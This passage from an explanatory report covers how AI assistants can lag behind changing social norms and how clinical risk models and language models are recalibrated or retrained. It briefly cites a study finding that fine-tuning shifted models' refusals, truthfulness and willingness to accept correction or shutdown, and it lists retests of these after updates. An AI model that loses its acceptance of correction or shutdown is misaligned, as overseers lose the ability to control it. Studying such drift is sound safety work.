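Here v is the speed at which outside forces such as new technology would move the environment, and κ is how strongly institutions respond to public opinion. If κ is 0.05, the environment moves at half of v without AI influence and a third of v with it. The record is still 50 steps behind, but the environment moves less in each step, so the record's distance from current norms falls from 50v in the simpler model to about 17v. An auditor would find the assistant closer to current norms than in the simpler model, partly because the assistant had slowed the change in those norms.

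### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes that people should adopt the environment's values, which is more reasonable when conventions change than when a society turns against refugee children. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish helpful from harmful change, and that a pull towards past values might sometimes protect people.

They also prove that when the environment moves steadily, any increase in α leaves the user worse off. This follows largely from the set-up, in which the record always trails the user and the user always trails the environment, so the assistant can only pull the user backwards. A real assistant might have read a new law or medical guideline before its user had, and could then pull the user forwards.

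The persuasion experiments are also weak evidence that assistants pull people back towards their past views, because the conversations about conspiracy theories moved people away from beliefs they already held. That assumption best fits an assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations and tends to agree with the user.

A chatbot that follows its developer's values might instead pull everyone towards the same point. Tomašev and colleagues model this too. Suppose two groups live in different circumstances, for which the best values are +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at 0. If the record follows the developer's values as strongly as the user's, and the other settings keep their defaults, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5. The gap between them halves even though they never meet, and neither group ends up with the values that suit it best.

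Finally, the simulations assume that everyone has an assistant and that all assistants work the same way. If only half the population used one and the two halves never influenced each other, the average lag would be 30 steps instead of 40. The simulations also don't include young people with different attitudes replacing older ones, so Tomašev and colleagues regard the results as applying only within a generation. They describe the model as a way to choose questions for richer simulations and studies of real people, not as a substitute for them.

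### Evidence from chatbot conversations

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes a different feedback loop, in which a chatbot learns beliefs from its users and repeats them back. The users treat the chatbot as an independent source, so they count their own opinions twice, and the chatbot then learns the strengthened opinions. In its mathematical model, a group becomes permanently convinced of something false if:

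number of users × chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot > 1

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth as much. With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so slightly more trust on either side would cross the threshold. Above it, the shared error gains weight faster than new evidence does. Having more users does not necessarily push the product over the threshold, because a chatbot with millions of users would probably give each of them much less weight.

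The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each simulated person started with an opinion taken from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose only information was the group's beliefs. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. This may reflect how language models behave more than how people do, since one model played every part and no new evidence entered the discussion.

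The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. The researchers picked out the ideas related to morality, politics or religion and measured how varied they were. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three of the site's switches to a new model version that they could test, though other measures gave mixed results for one of the switches.

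The researchers repeated the analysis on the most active 1% of users to check whether the trend only reflected different people joining the site. Variety was lower after updates on all six measures, but the drop was statistically significant on only two, and not on the main measure (p = 0.07). They call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version might, for example, be better at certain tasks, so people use it for fewer kinds of things.

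Even if the updates did cause the drops, less variety in what people write about does not show that their values are out of date or that they agree more. Users could all discuss the same election and disagree bitterly. The study is therefore modest evidence that chatbots affect what their users write about, but it provides little evidence on whether chatbots slow moral change.

### Opinion with and without the chatbot

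A chatbot's influence on its users could still weaken the norm monitor described earlier. Suppose 60% of people accept a chatbot's answer when the chatbot is released. Without the chatbot, that share would have fallen to 50%, but among its users it falls only to 58%. If 70% of the panel use the chatbot and the rest are unaffected by it, the share across the whole panel falls to 55.6%. To detect this smaller change as reliably, the auditor would need about 2,000 people per wave instead of 385.

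The auditor could survey people who don't use the chatbot, much as Feng and colleagues monitor untreated patients. The same assumptions would apply. Non-users may be older or more suspicious of technology, which doesn't bias the comparison over time if the difference between them and users stays constant. It probably won't, because the people who still avoid a popular product after five years are unlikely to resemble those who avoided it at first. Non-users also talk to users, so they may absorb the chatbot's views second-hand.

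An experiment would be more reliable. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* suggests a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers. An auditor could use such an extension to show half the volunteers the usual answer and half a neutral one, then ask both groups for their own opinions some months later. The difference would show how far the chatbot had changed its users' opinions, but not its effect on people who never used it.

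The auditor would still have to decide which opinion counts. In medicine, a warning should clearly be checked against the patient's risk without treatment, because doctors need to know that risk to decide whom to treat. It is less clear that a chatbot's norms should be checked against the opinions people would hold without it. If users kept their view because the chatbot gave them good reasons, their agreement is real and the auditor should probably count it. If they kept it because they rarely heard another view, the case for using the opinions of people the chatbot did not influence is stronger.

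## Deciding whether to leave, recalibrate or retrain a model

Once a hospital knows that a risk model has drifted, and that the model's own warnings did not cause the apparent error, it has to decide how much to change the model, from leaving it alone to rebuilding it from scratch. Larger updates can correct more kinds of error, but they need more data and can introduce new errors.

### From no change to a new model

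| Update | Numbers to estimate | What it needs | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | Enough outcomes to check calibration | Leaving a harmful error in place |
| New intercept | 1 | Predictions and outcomes | Missing errors in the spread or the weights |
| New intercept and slope | 2 | Predictions and outcomes, from more patients | Missing errors in single weights |
| Re-estimated weights | Every weight and the intercept | Full records of every characteristic in the model | Overfitting |
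| Added predictors | The same, plus at least one per addition | Records that include the new measurement | More overfitting |
| New model | All of them, after choosing the predictors | A large new study | Discarding what earlier studies found |

Overfitting means a model learns chance patterns in one set of patients and so predicts badly for others. The risk grows with the number of values estimated from the same data.

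*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviews 70 papers of advice on these choices. It reports a rule of thumb that even checking a model's calibration takes at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. When deaths are rare, a new intercept based on 100 deaths has a standard error of about 1/√100, or 0.1, so the corrected odds could still be wrong by about 20% in either direction.

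Re-estimating the weights takes more data as the number of predictors grows. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025) gives the example of a three-predictor model of the risk of a foot ulcer in people with diabetes. Updating it would take data from at least 453 patients, 27 of them with an ulcer, to keep the model stable across the whole population. Precise predictions for individuals might take more. At the high end, *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* (2026) notes that the data for EuroSCORE II came from 154 hospitals in 43 countries.

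Building a new model can still be worthwhile, because a new intercept and slope don't change how the old one ranks patients. In *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model*, the new model had an AUC of 0.871, against 0.761 for the old logistic one. But Binuya and colleagues think researchers build new models too often. They count about 60 models for breast cancer prognosis, most of which use the same predictors.

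### Correcting EuroSCORE with one number

By March 2011, the original EuroSCORE predicted an average risk of 7.6% for heart surgery patients in England and Wales, of whom 2.8% died. The smallest correction moves the first figure to the second on the log-odds scale:

shift = logit(0.028) − logit(0.076) = −3.55 − (−2.50) = −1.05

A hospital would add −1.05 to the constant in EuroSCORE's equation and leave every weight unchanged. This multiplies each patient's odds of death by e^(−1.05), or 0.35. A woman with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. Her corrected odds are 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875, a risk of 8.0%. If her surgeon declined to operate on patients with a risk above 15%, the correction would change the decision.

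The figure of −1.05 is approximate because it treats every patient as having the average risk. Suppose 90% of patients had a predicted risk of 3% and the other 10% had a risk of 49%. The mean would be 7.6%, but shifting everyone's log-odds by −1.05 would lower it only to 3.5%. Reaching 2.8% would take a shift of about −1.31. With individual patients' data, software can search for the exact shift that makes the mean prediction equal the observed rate.

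A second number, the slope, corrects the spread of the predictions. In *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017) used 822 new patients to check a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. The average prediction was right, but the slope was 1.25, so the predictions were too moderate. Correcting the slope and intercept together changes a predicted risk of 10% to about 7%, and one of 80% to about 87%.

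### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

A statistician could test each kind of update against the original model and adopt whichever gave a significant improvement. But several tests give several chances of a false alarm, and more than one update may pass. Vergouwe and colleagues' closed testing procedure instead fits the fullest update and checks whether something smaller would do almost as well:

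1. Re-estimate all the weights on the new patients. If the original model does not fit significantly worse than this version, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the re-estimated model with one that has only a new intercept. If the new intercept does not fit significantly worse, adopt it.
3. Otherwise, make the same comparison for a new intercept and slope. If this version also fits significantly worse, adopt the re-estimated weights.

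Each comparison uses a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much more probable the observed outcomes are under one version of the model than under the other, allowing for the extra parameters estimated.

Vergouwe and colleagues tried the procedure on a model that identifies slow-growing prostate cancers. Its developers had used data from men diagnosed in ordinary practice, 20% of whom had slow-growing cancers. Among 278 men from a screening programme, the share was 49%. The original model failed the first test (p < 0.001), but the model with a new intercept passed the second (p = 0.40), so the procedure stopped there. Re-estimating all seven weights would have made the predictions too extreme for future patients, with an expected slope of 0.86, or 0.76 if only the first 100 men had been available.

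The procedure selected re-estimation of the weights for the brain injury model. It selected the same update for a model of serious infection in children with fever, although that model was already close to correct and re-estimation raised its c-statistic only from 0.76 to 0.77. The sample of 2,019 children was large enough for the test to detect differences too small to matter much. A significant result therefore shows that a fuller update fits better, but the improvement may be too small to help anyone.

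The likelihood ratio test suits regression models because statisticians can count their weights. *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a version that also works for machine learning models. It measures each candidate's accuracy on many resampled sets of patients and picks the simplest one that is not significantly less accurate than the best.

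In simulations, its recommendations generally matched the kind of drift:

| What changed | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No update |
| Mix of patients | No update or a modest recalibration |
| Overall rate of the outcome | New intercept |
| Links between characteristics and the outcome | Refitting the model |

The recommended updates calibrated the model at least as well as more complex ones did. On real admissions to US veterans' hospitals, however, small samples sometimes led the test to recommend a simpler update than later results justified. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes a later study in which Davis and colleagues used the test to maintain a kidney injury model for six years. They retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, which gave better calibration in a comparison that included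 a model retrained every year.

### Updating again and again

A hospital that updates a model regularly can also accumulate errors. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested this on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model using data on American patients from 2007 to 2009. They then simulated updating it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, while mortality fell from about 18% to 13%, and tested each update on the next quarter's patients. Lower Brier scores are better, and the ideal calibration slope is 1.

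| Strategy | Updates | Brier score | AUC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| New intercept every quarter | 24 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| New intercept and slope every quarter | 24 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing every quarter | 12 | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Re-estimated weights every quarter | 24 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Re-estimating the weights did not improve the Brier score compared with leaving the model alone, and it made the model worse at ranking patients. Each quarter had only about 456 patients and 60 deaths from which to estimate 15 parameters. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had the large rise in creatinine that the model used as a predictor, so its weight could not be estimated. When the researchers used the latest two years of data for each update, re-estimation at best matched recalibration on the Brier score.

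Closed testing did not fully protect the model from overfitting. Schnellinger and colleagues report that it left the model unchanged in 12 quarters but re-estimated the weights in five. Those re-estimates probably explain most of the poor slope. Although closed testing is designed to prevent overfitting, it can still choose an overfitted model when each sample is small.

The simulation also gave every strategy an unrealistic advantage. It used each quarter's outcomes to update the model for the next quarter, but a hospital would have had to wait a year to learn who survived.

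The New York team that monitored its COVID-19 models with a moving window of 2,000 patients did allow for this delay. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, the researchers waited 28 days for outcomes, and updated a model when the average gap between predicted and observed survival exceeded three percentage points. Survival had risen from 77% among the earliest patients to 89% among the 25,677 later ones. For the team's main model, the average gap among the later patients was:

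- 11.9 points with no updates;
- 2.1 points with new intercepts;
- 1.6 points with new intercepts and slopes;
- 1.4 points with re-estimated weights.

Changing one number therefore reduced the error by over 90% as much as the fullest of these updates did. The team chose to update the intercept and slope, partly because this needs fewer patients than re-estimation. Re-estimation worked better here than it had for lung transplants, probably because 2,000 COVID-19 patients included far more deaths than three months of transplants did.

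### When to leave drift alone

A measurable error matters only if it leads to worse decisions. Net benefit, a measure of how useful a model's predictions are to someone who acts on them, gives a way to check this:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients, and t is the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of at least 10% accepts up to nine needless treatments for each patient who needs one, so a false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive.

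Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop an infection. A model flags 300, including 80 of those 100. Its net benefit at a threshold of 10% is 0.080 − 0.220/9, or about 0.056. This is worth the same as correctly treating 56 patients in every 1,000 and treating nobody needlessly. Treating everybody would give 0.100 − 0.900/9 = 0, the same as treating nobody.

Drift does most harm when it moves patients across the treatment threshold. If the model now predicts 12% for patients whose real risk is 8%, they will get treatment they should not have. If it predicts 40% for patients whose real risk is 30%, the doctor will treat them either way, so the net benefit will not change. Without updates, the COVID-19 models drifted so far that their net benefit was negative over a wide range of thresholds, meaning doctors would have made better decisions by ignoring them.

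By contrast, the sepsis and delirium models in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) stayed useful although their calibration shifted, since net benefit at the relevant thresholds did not differ significantly between any two years. This is probably because the models were miscalibrated mainly at higher probabilities, while the alert thresholds at one of the two German hospitals, a community hospital, were only 2.7% for sepsis and 2.4% for delirium. A patient with a predicted risk of 40% would therefore trigger an alert even if the real risk was 20%.

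That result does not rule out a change for the staff. Between 2018 and 2021, the share of the community hospital's patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2%, although sepsis was no more common. At a threshold of 2.7%, net benefit gives about 36 false alarms the same weight as one correct alert. Even if all 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients were false, they would reduce net benefit only as much as missing one or two patients with sepsis. The actual harm would be much greater if nurses began to ignore the alerts.

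Another reason to wait is that nobody yet knows the cause. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) imagine that one hospital builds a model to predict cancer recurrence, and that the model is miscalibrated at a second hospital because pathologists there grade tumours differently. If the second hospital is about to adopt the first one's grading method, the original model would soon be well calibrated there without any changes, so recalibrating it would introduce an error.

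Swaminathan and colleagues also criticise researchers who adjusted the Framingham heart disease model for particular ethnic groups without asking why it was wrong for those groups. Giving one group its own intercept has the same effect as adding race to the model, so a routine correction can bring back something like the race multiplier in the old kidney equation.

They accept that hospitals often lack the time and data for a full investigation, but argue that partial knowledge of the cause still helps. The COVID-19 results suggest that automatic recalibration is defensible when conditions change fast and the outcome is clear-cut, such as death. It is harder to defend when the drift might come from a change in how doctors record or diagnose an illness.

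### Waiting for enough new data

After a sudden change, old data may be misleading and new data are scarce. Retraining immediately risks overfitting, but waiting keeps the outdated model in use. *When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) proposes a test called CALIPER that estimates, without retraining the model, when enough data have arrived to retrain it.

CALIPER tests for regularity in the data collected since the alarm. It predicts each new observation from earlier ones, first weighting all earlier moments equally, then giving more and more weight to moments when conditions were similar. For example, it might predict a car's next speed mainly from times when the car was moving and turning in much the same way. If the total error never rises as similar moments get more weight, similar conditions are followed by similar observations, and the data probably contain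 a pattern that a new model could learn.

The test also requires enough similar moments, which it measures by the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Four moments count as four if their weights are equal, but as only 2.3 if their weights are 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The required number rises with the number of variables in the data.

Fujiwara and colleagues compared CALIPER with retraining on a fixed number of observations (128, 512 or 2,048), using data from human movement, car sensors, a simulated chemical plant and chaotic mathematical systems. No fixed size was best for all the data. For one type of neural network, 512 was the best fixed size for the chemical plant and the worst for human movement. CALIPER usually came close to or beat the best fixed size. Retraining with CALIPER generally did better than adjusting the model slightly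 after every observation, though one model of the car data did better with small adjustments.

None of the data came from hospitals. CALIPER relies on each observation depending on the one before, as successive readings from one patient's monitor might. Successive admissions involve different people, so one patient's results give little information about the next patient's. CALIPER also doesn't check whether anyone has recorded the outcomes needed for retraining. For most clinical risk models, a count of recent outcomes is a more relevant guide.

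### The same choice for norms

The size of an update to a model's norms is better measured by how many answers it changes than by how many parameters it re-estimates, which is the usual measure for risk models. Re-estimating only a risk model's intercept changes every prediction. Suppose a moderation model wrongly removes posts in which people use a reclaimed word for themselves. Allowing that use would affect a few posts. Making the model more tolerant of insults in general might take no more work, but it would change many decisions that were right.

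A developer could apply the logic of closed testing by comparing a narrow correction with a broader one on the same test cases, and adopting the broader one only if it is clearly better. If the broader correction fixes five cases that the narrow one misses and breaks none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5^5), so by the usual 5% standard the developer should keep the narrow one. This is only an analogy, and Binuya and colleagues found no guidance on updating deep neural networks even for clinical risks.

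How much evidence is needed depends on the standard. One document can be enough to show that a written standard has changed, but detecting a change in public attitudes takes hundreds of judgements. Neither kind of evidence shows that the change will last. For example, the federal vaccine schedule of January 2026 stood for only about ten weeks.

The developer also needs enough examples to teach the model the new norm. A model trained on only a handful of posts by people reclaiming a slur might overfit and treat the word as harmless from anyone. CALIPER would not help here, because it would analyse only the posts, not people's opinions of them.

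Some changes in attitude don't require updating the model. If a website removes posts that most people find insulting, and the share who find a certain joke insulting falls from 90% to 70%, it should still remove the joke. When the share is closer to the threshold for removal, someone has to decide how many wrongly deleted posts are as bad as one insult left online. Doctors make a similar choice when they set the threshold t, but they can at least refer to the harms of the treatment and the disease. How the website weighs the two errors is itself a norm, and people who are often insulted may weigh them differently from people whose posts are often removed.

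A needless update can spoil answers that were right, as repeated re-estimation spoiled the lung transplant model. Testing the update also costs money, and people who rely on the model have to get used to different behaviour. An auditor would need to collect a new set of typical answers before monitoring could continue. Leaving an outdated norm in place burdens the developer much less, because most of the harm falls on the people whose posts the model wrongly deletes or who follow its old advice. A developer that considered only its own interests would probably update too late.

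## Changing the norms of a language model

A developer can change how a model behaves by giving it new text or by changing its weights. New text takes effect at once and is easy to withdraw, so a developer following the rule of preferring the smallest sufficient update would try it first. Changing the weights affects everyone who uses the model but can unintentionally change other behaviour.

### Supplying current rules with each request

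A company can put a short rule in the system prompt, but a library of medical guidelines is usually too long for that, so companies use retrieval. Software divides the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the request.

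The search may find an old edition, or a passage about a different group of patients. Even with the right passage, the model may repeat what it learned in training. It calculates each next word from its weights and the supplied text together, with no guarantee that the newer source will take priority. If training has made the old answer very probable, a paragraph in the prompt may not change it. Retrieval often helps, but on its own it made two small models worse at rejecting outdated medical advice, as described earlier.

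In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training itself makes a model harder to correct through the prompt. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one value or the other in six such pairs. At intervals during training, they asked each copy new questions, first without guidance and then with an instruction to answer according to one of the two values.

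At the start, the models could follow instructions to take either side. Early in training, they began to choose the trained side by default on nearly every question. With further training, they chose it even when the prompt asked for the other side. This also happened on topics that the training had left out, and two kinds of preference training had similar effects. When the models answered in their own words, it took more training before they stopped following instructions to take the other side.

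Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer recognise which answer expressed the requested view. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama models only to match answers to views. After this training, the models could follow both instructions on over 90% of questions, up from near zero, and their default answers mostly stayed the same. The similar wording of the two tasks may explain some of this recovery.

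The experiment suggests that the more strongly a developer trains today's norm into a model, the harder it may be to correct that norm later with a prompt. The problem is probably smaller in commercial models, whose training combines many aims. The experiment also used short descriptions of a value, while a retrieval system would supply passages from a guideline. A developer could still check before release whether a model can follow instructions that contradict its defaults, especially on subjects where attitudes are changing.

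The mathematics of preference training helps explain why a model can come to express one view almost every time. In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(β × difference in score), where β is the strength of the training. Suppose two answers start out equally probable and their scores differ by 0.2. After training with β at 5, the higher-scoring answer has a probability of 73%. With β at 25, its probability is 99.3%, although people's preference for it is no stronger.

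Dierking and colleagues propose that the developer set a target for how often the model expresses each view by default, and penalise the model for departing from it. In preliminary tests, this moved the model's answers closer to the target. The developer would still have to choose the target, and change it when opinion changed.

### Revising the written specification

Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to make its other guidance and training consistent with it. Even after Anthropic trains a model on a revised rule, the model may not behave as intended. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach something that conflicts with its Model Spec, and that no training covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new case.

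OpenAI has revised its document often. The first four revisions in this table come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and the last from a copy of the company's announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | New order of authority for instructions; rules for models that take actions on a user's behalf |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on signs of delusion or mania, and on emotional reliance on a chatbot |
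| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer guidance on teenagers and on false premises; removal of advice meant for older kinds of model |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; some new defaults; removal of most detailed style rules |

These revisions were about six weeks to eight months apart. Many of the changes concern new products or particular groups of users, and none of the announcements gives a shift in public attitudes as the reason. The advice that OpenAI removed in August was outdated, apparently because of changes in the models rather than in society.

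Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from many departments approve the final text. For a revision in February 2025, OpenAI also drew on pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI acknowledged that these studies did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives.

Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Anthropic made the change partly because Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. The new document relies more on explaining principles, though it keeps some absolute bans, such as on helping to make biological weapons. Many people inside and outside Anthropic contributed, as did several Claude models. The models' involvement could let an older model's norms influence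 the rules for newer ones, although people can reject its suggestions. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

Principles may need revising less often than detailed rules. In the earlier example of the reclaimed slur, the principle against insults still held after the rule against a particular word became outdated.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of scenarios that OpenAI uses to test its models against the Model Spec. Newer models comply better, and OpenAI attributes a small part of the difference to judging older models by more recent rules. A researcher could measure this part by scoring each older model on both the rules in force when OpenAI trained it and the current rules.

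### Giving old judgments less weight

Preference training normally treats a judgment from five years ago as equal to one from last week. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted a common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), to favour recent judgments. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of answers, making the one people chose more probable relative to the one they rejected. The new method, non-stationary DPO, first presented in 2024, multiplies each pair's contribution by a weight:

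loss for one pair = −γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)

T is the present and t is when someone made the judgment. The quantity h measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and σ converts h into a probability. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The newest judgments, from one step before the present, have a weight of 1.

With a discount of 0.95 a month, a judgment a year older than the newest has a weight of 0.95^12, or 0.54. At two years the weight is 0.29, and at five years it is 0.05. Discounting also leaves the model with less evidence to learn from. Five years of equal monthly batches would count as only about 36 months' worth by the formula for effective sample size given earlier.

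Suppose 80% of people have long wanted a chatbot to advise employees against telling their manager about their depression, but now 80% want it to advise openness. Each month, the developer collects the same number of judgments and retrains the model to give whichever answer has more weighted support. With a monthly discount of 0.95, the advice changes about 14 months after opinion does.

If opinion flips back after two years, the model keeps advising openness for about seven more months, so its advice differs from the majority view for 21 months in all. With equal weights and a long enough history, the model would never have changed its advice, which would have differed from the majority view for 24 months but matched it as soon as opinion returned. Discounting helps much more if the new attitude lasts. A discount of 0.90 would cut the first delay to about seven months, but it would also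 make the model more sensitive to brief changes and random variation.

Son and colleagues tested the method on simulated changes in preferences. In some experiments they labelled the data with one automated judge and then switched to another, either suddenly or gradually. Their method did significantly better than ordinary DPO when preferences changed, and about as well when they did not. These results do not show how well the method would follow a real change in public opinion over several years.

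The method also applies the same discount to judgments on every subject. Judgments about forms of address may go out of date quickly, but there is little reason to discount an old judgment that torture is wrong. A developer could set different discounts for different subjects, but someone would then have to decide which norms should last. If the two answers in each pair express the same values, as they often do, changing the weights will provide little new information about values.

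### Shifting a model's sense of the date

A model may have learned the current answer but still give an older one. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tried to correct this for factual questions. They used Wikipedia tables to build a set of 20,148 questions, each of which had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers matched the correct answers for 2019 most closely.

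The researchers fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with the answers that were correct in a chosen year. They picked questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly, so that it would use what it knew instead of memorising new facts. The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages. Fine-tuning improved the model's score on 2022 answers by up to 62%, although neither the training nor the test questions mentioned a year. Fine-tuning towards 2010 raised the score for that year to as much as 2.8 times its original level.

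A model that answers every question as if it were 2022 may guess when it knows only an older answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tried teaching the model to use the latest year for which it seemed to know the answer, which worked better across earlier years.

The experiment is now historical, and it did not test norms. Its method might help with medical recommendations, since models seem to learn both old and new guidelines and confuse their dates. Attitudes are harder to correct this way, because a text that treats a word as an insult seldom states when people felt that way. The method also can't supply a norm that emerged after the training data ended.

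### Editing individual moral judgments

Model editing is meant to change one thing a model has learned without affecting the rest. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested this on more than 1,200 moral judgments, which they generated mainly with GPT-4. One edit changed the word that completes "Cheating on an exam illustrates..." from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They chose unlikely judgments like this to make the test harder.

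They compared five methods, mainly on GPT2-XL, a model from 2019:

- **Fine-tuning** adjusts the weights in one layer of the model.
- **LoRA** trains a small removable set of extra weights, called an adapter.
- **ROME** calculates a change to one layer that links a particular phrase to a new answer.
- **SERAC** leaves the model alone and sends relevant requests to a second model.
- **IKE** puts examples of the new judgment in the prompt.

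The table shows the average share of prompts for which each method produced the new judgment, with 1 as the maximum.

| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

All the methods except fine-tuning worked almost perfectly on the original wording, but some generalised better than others. ROME did badly on reworded actions, probably because it attached the change to the original phrase. A model edited this way might give the new judgment about "cheating on an exam" but the old one about "committing academic dishonesty". LoRA generalised best, and Ripa and Davies consider it the more practical choice.

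They found almost no spillover into judgments that should have stayed the same, but they warn that their test was limited because it measured the absolute change in a word's probability. An edit that made a word ten times as probable, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001, would change the score by only 0.0009, which was LoRA's average. The test could therefore miss a large relative change in an improbable answer.

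Completing a sentence with a different word is also much simpler than giving advice. An edited model might call an action "creative" and still tell a student not to do it. It is also not always clear how far a moral edit should spread. If people come to think that going to work with a bad cough is careless, the same reasoning may apply to visiting a care home, but perhaps not to a walk in the park. Someone has to decide which related answers should change before anyone can call the other changes spillover.

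### What to retest after an update

Training for one purpose can affect behaviour that seems unrelated. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models (1.7 to 8 billion weights) on mathematics and programming, then measured 15 other aspects of behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, and willingness to accept correction or shutdown.

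Supervised fine-tuning changed these measures by an average of 4.96 percentage points, compared with 1.53 for reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. Using a margin of five points, the researchers classified 18 of 60 combinations of model and measure as shifted after fine-tuning, but only three after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning had its largest effects on safety, factuality and the tests of human control. About half the changes were improvements, so an average that let gains and losses cancel would have hidden most of them.

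Elcock and colleagues reduced the drift by penalising the model for departing from its original behaviour. In the two models they tested this on, the strongest penalty cut the average change from 4.68 points to 2.29. But the penalty also reversed some improvements, so when developers update a model's norms, it might also limit the intended change. Stopping training early is unlikely to solve the problem, because much of the drift had appeared by the time the models learned the task.

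The study did not test updates of norms. But if lessons in mathematics can alter a model's refusals, a developer should not assume that lessons about manners will leave them alone. After any such change to the weights, the developer should retest:

- the new norm, in different wordings and full conversations, including cases where the old answer is still right;
- related norms, such as how the model treats other insults after it learns that people have reclaimed one;
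- refusal of dangerous requests, including when users try to trick the model;
- truthfulness, and whether the model invents facts;
- acceptance of correction and shutdown, and other tests of human control;
- ability to follow instructions, including instructions to depart from the new norm where that is allowed.

Each test needs enough cases to detect a harmful change. Detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 90% would take about 430 dangerous requests for each version of the model, by the formula used earlier for survey panels.

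### Keeping some norms while replacing others

Researchers call repeated updating of this kind continual alignment. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, distinguish two problems that such work often confuses. A model may forget a norm that it should have kept, or a new norm may conflict with an old one. Most methods address only forgetting. In simplified form, they minimise:

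training loss = mismatch with current preferences + λ × distance from earlier behaviour

A large λ protects the outdated norm as well as the norms that should stay, and the formula doesn't identify which is which. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping safety rules in a fixed part of the model and putting other preferences in adapters. That might prevent an update from accidentally weakening a safety rule, but it would make an outdated safety rule harder to replace. They also found no dedicated benchmark for updates in which norms conflict.

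The table compares the main ways to change a model's norms. If a method alters the original weights, the developer can undo the change only by restoring a saved copy, which also removes any later improvements.

| Method | Speed | Reach | How to undo it | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current text in the prompt | Hours | Only requests that include the text | Delete the text | The model may ignore it, or the search may find the wrong text |
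| Revised specification | Often weeks or months, because training must follow | Models trained on the new version | Restore the old text and a saved model | Possible drift in safety and factuality |
| Discounted preference training | Needs enough new judgments | Every subject in the data | Restore a saved model | Discards old judgments that are still sound |
| Fine-tuning to a date | One round of training | Tested only on facts | Restore a saved model | May encourage guesses about recent changes |
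| Editing one judgment | Usually quicker than broad retraining | One judgment and some rewordings | Remove the adapter or stored edit, or restore a saved model | Poorly measured spillover |

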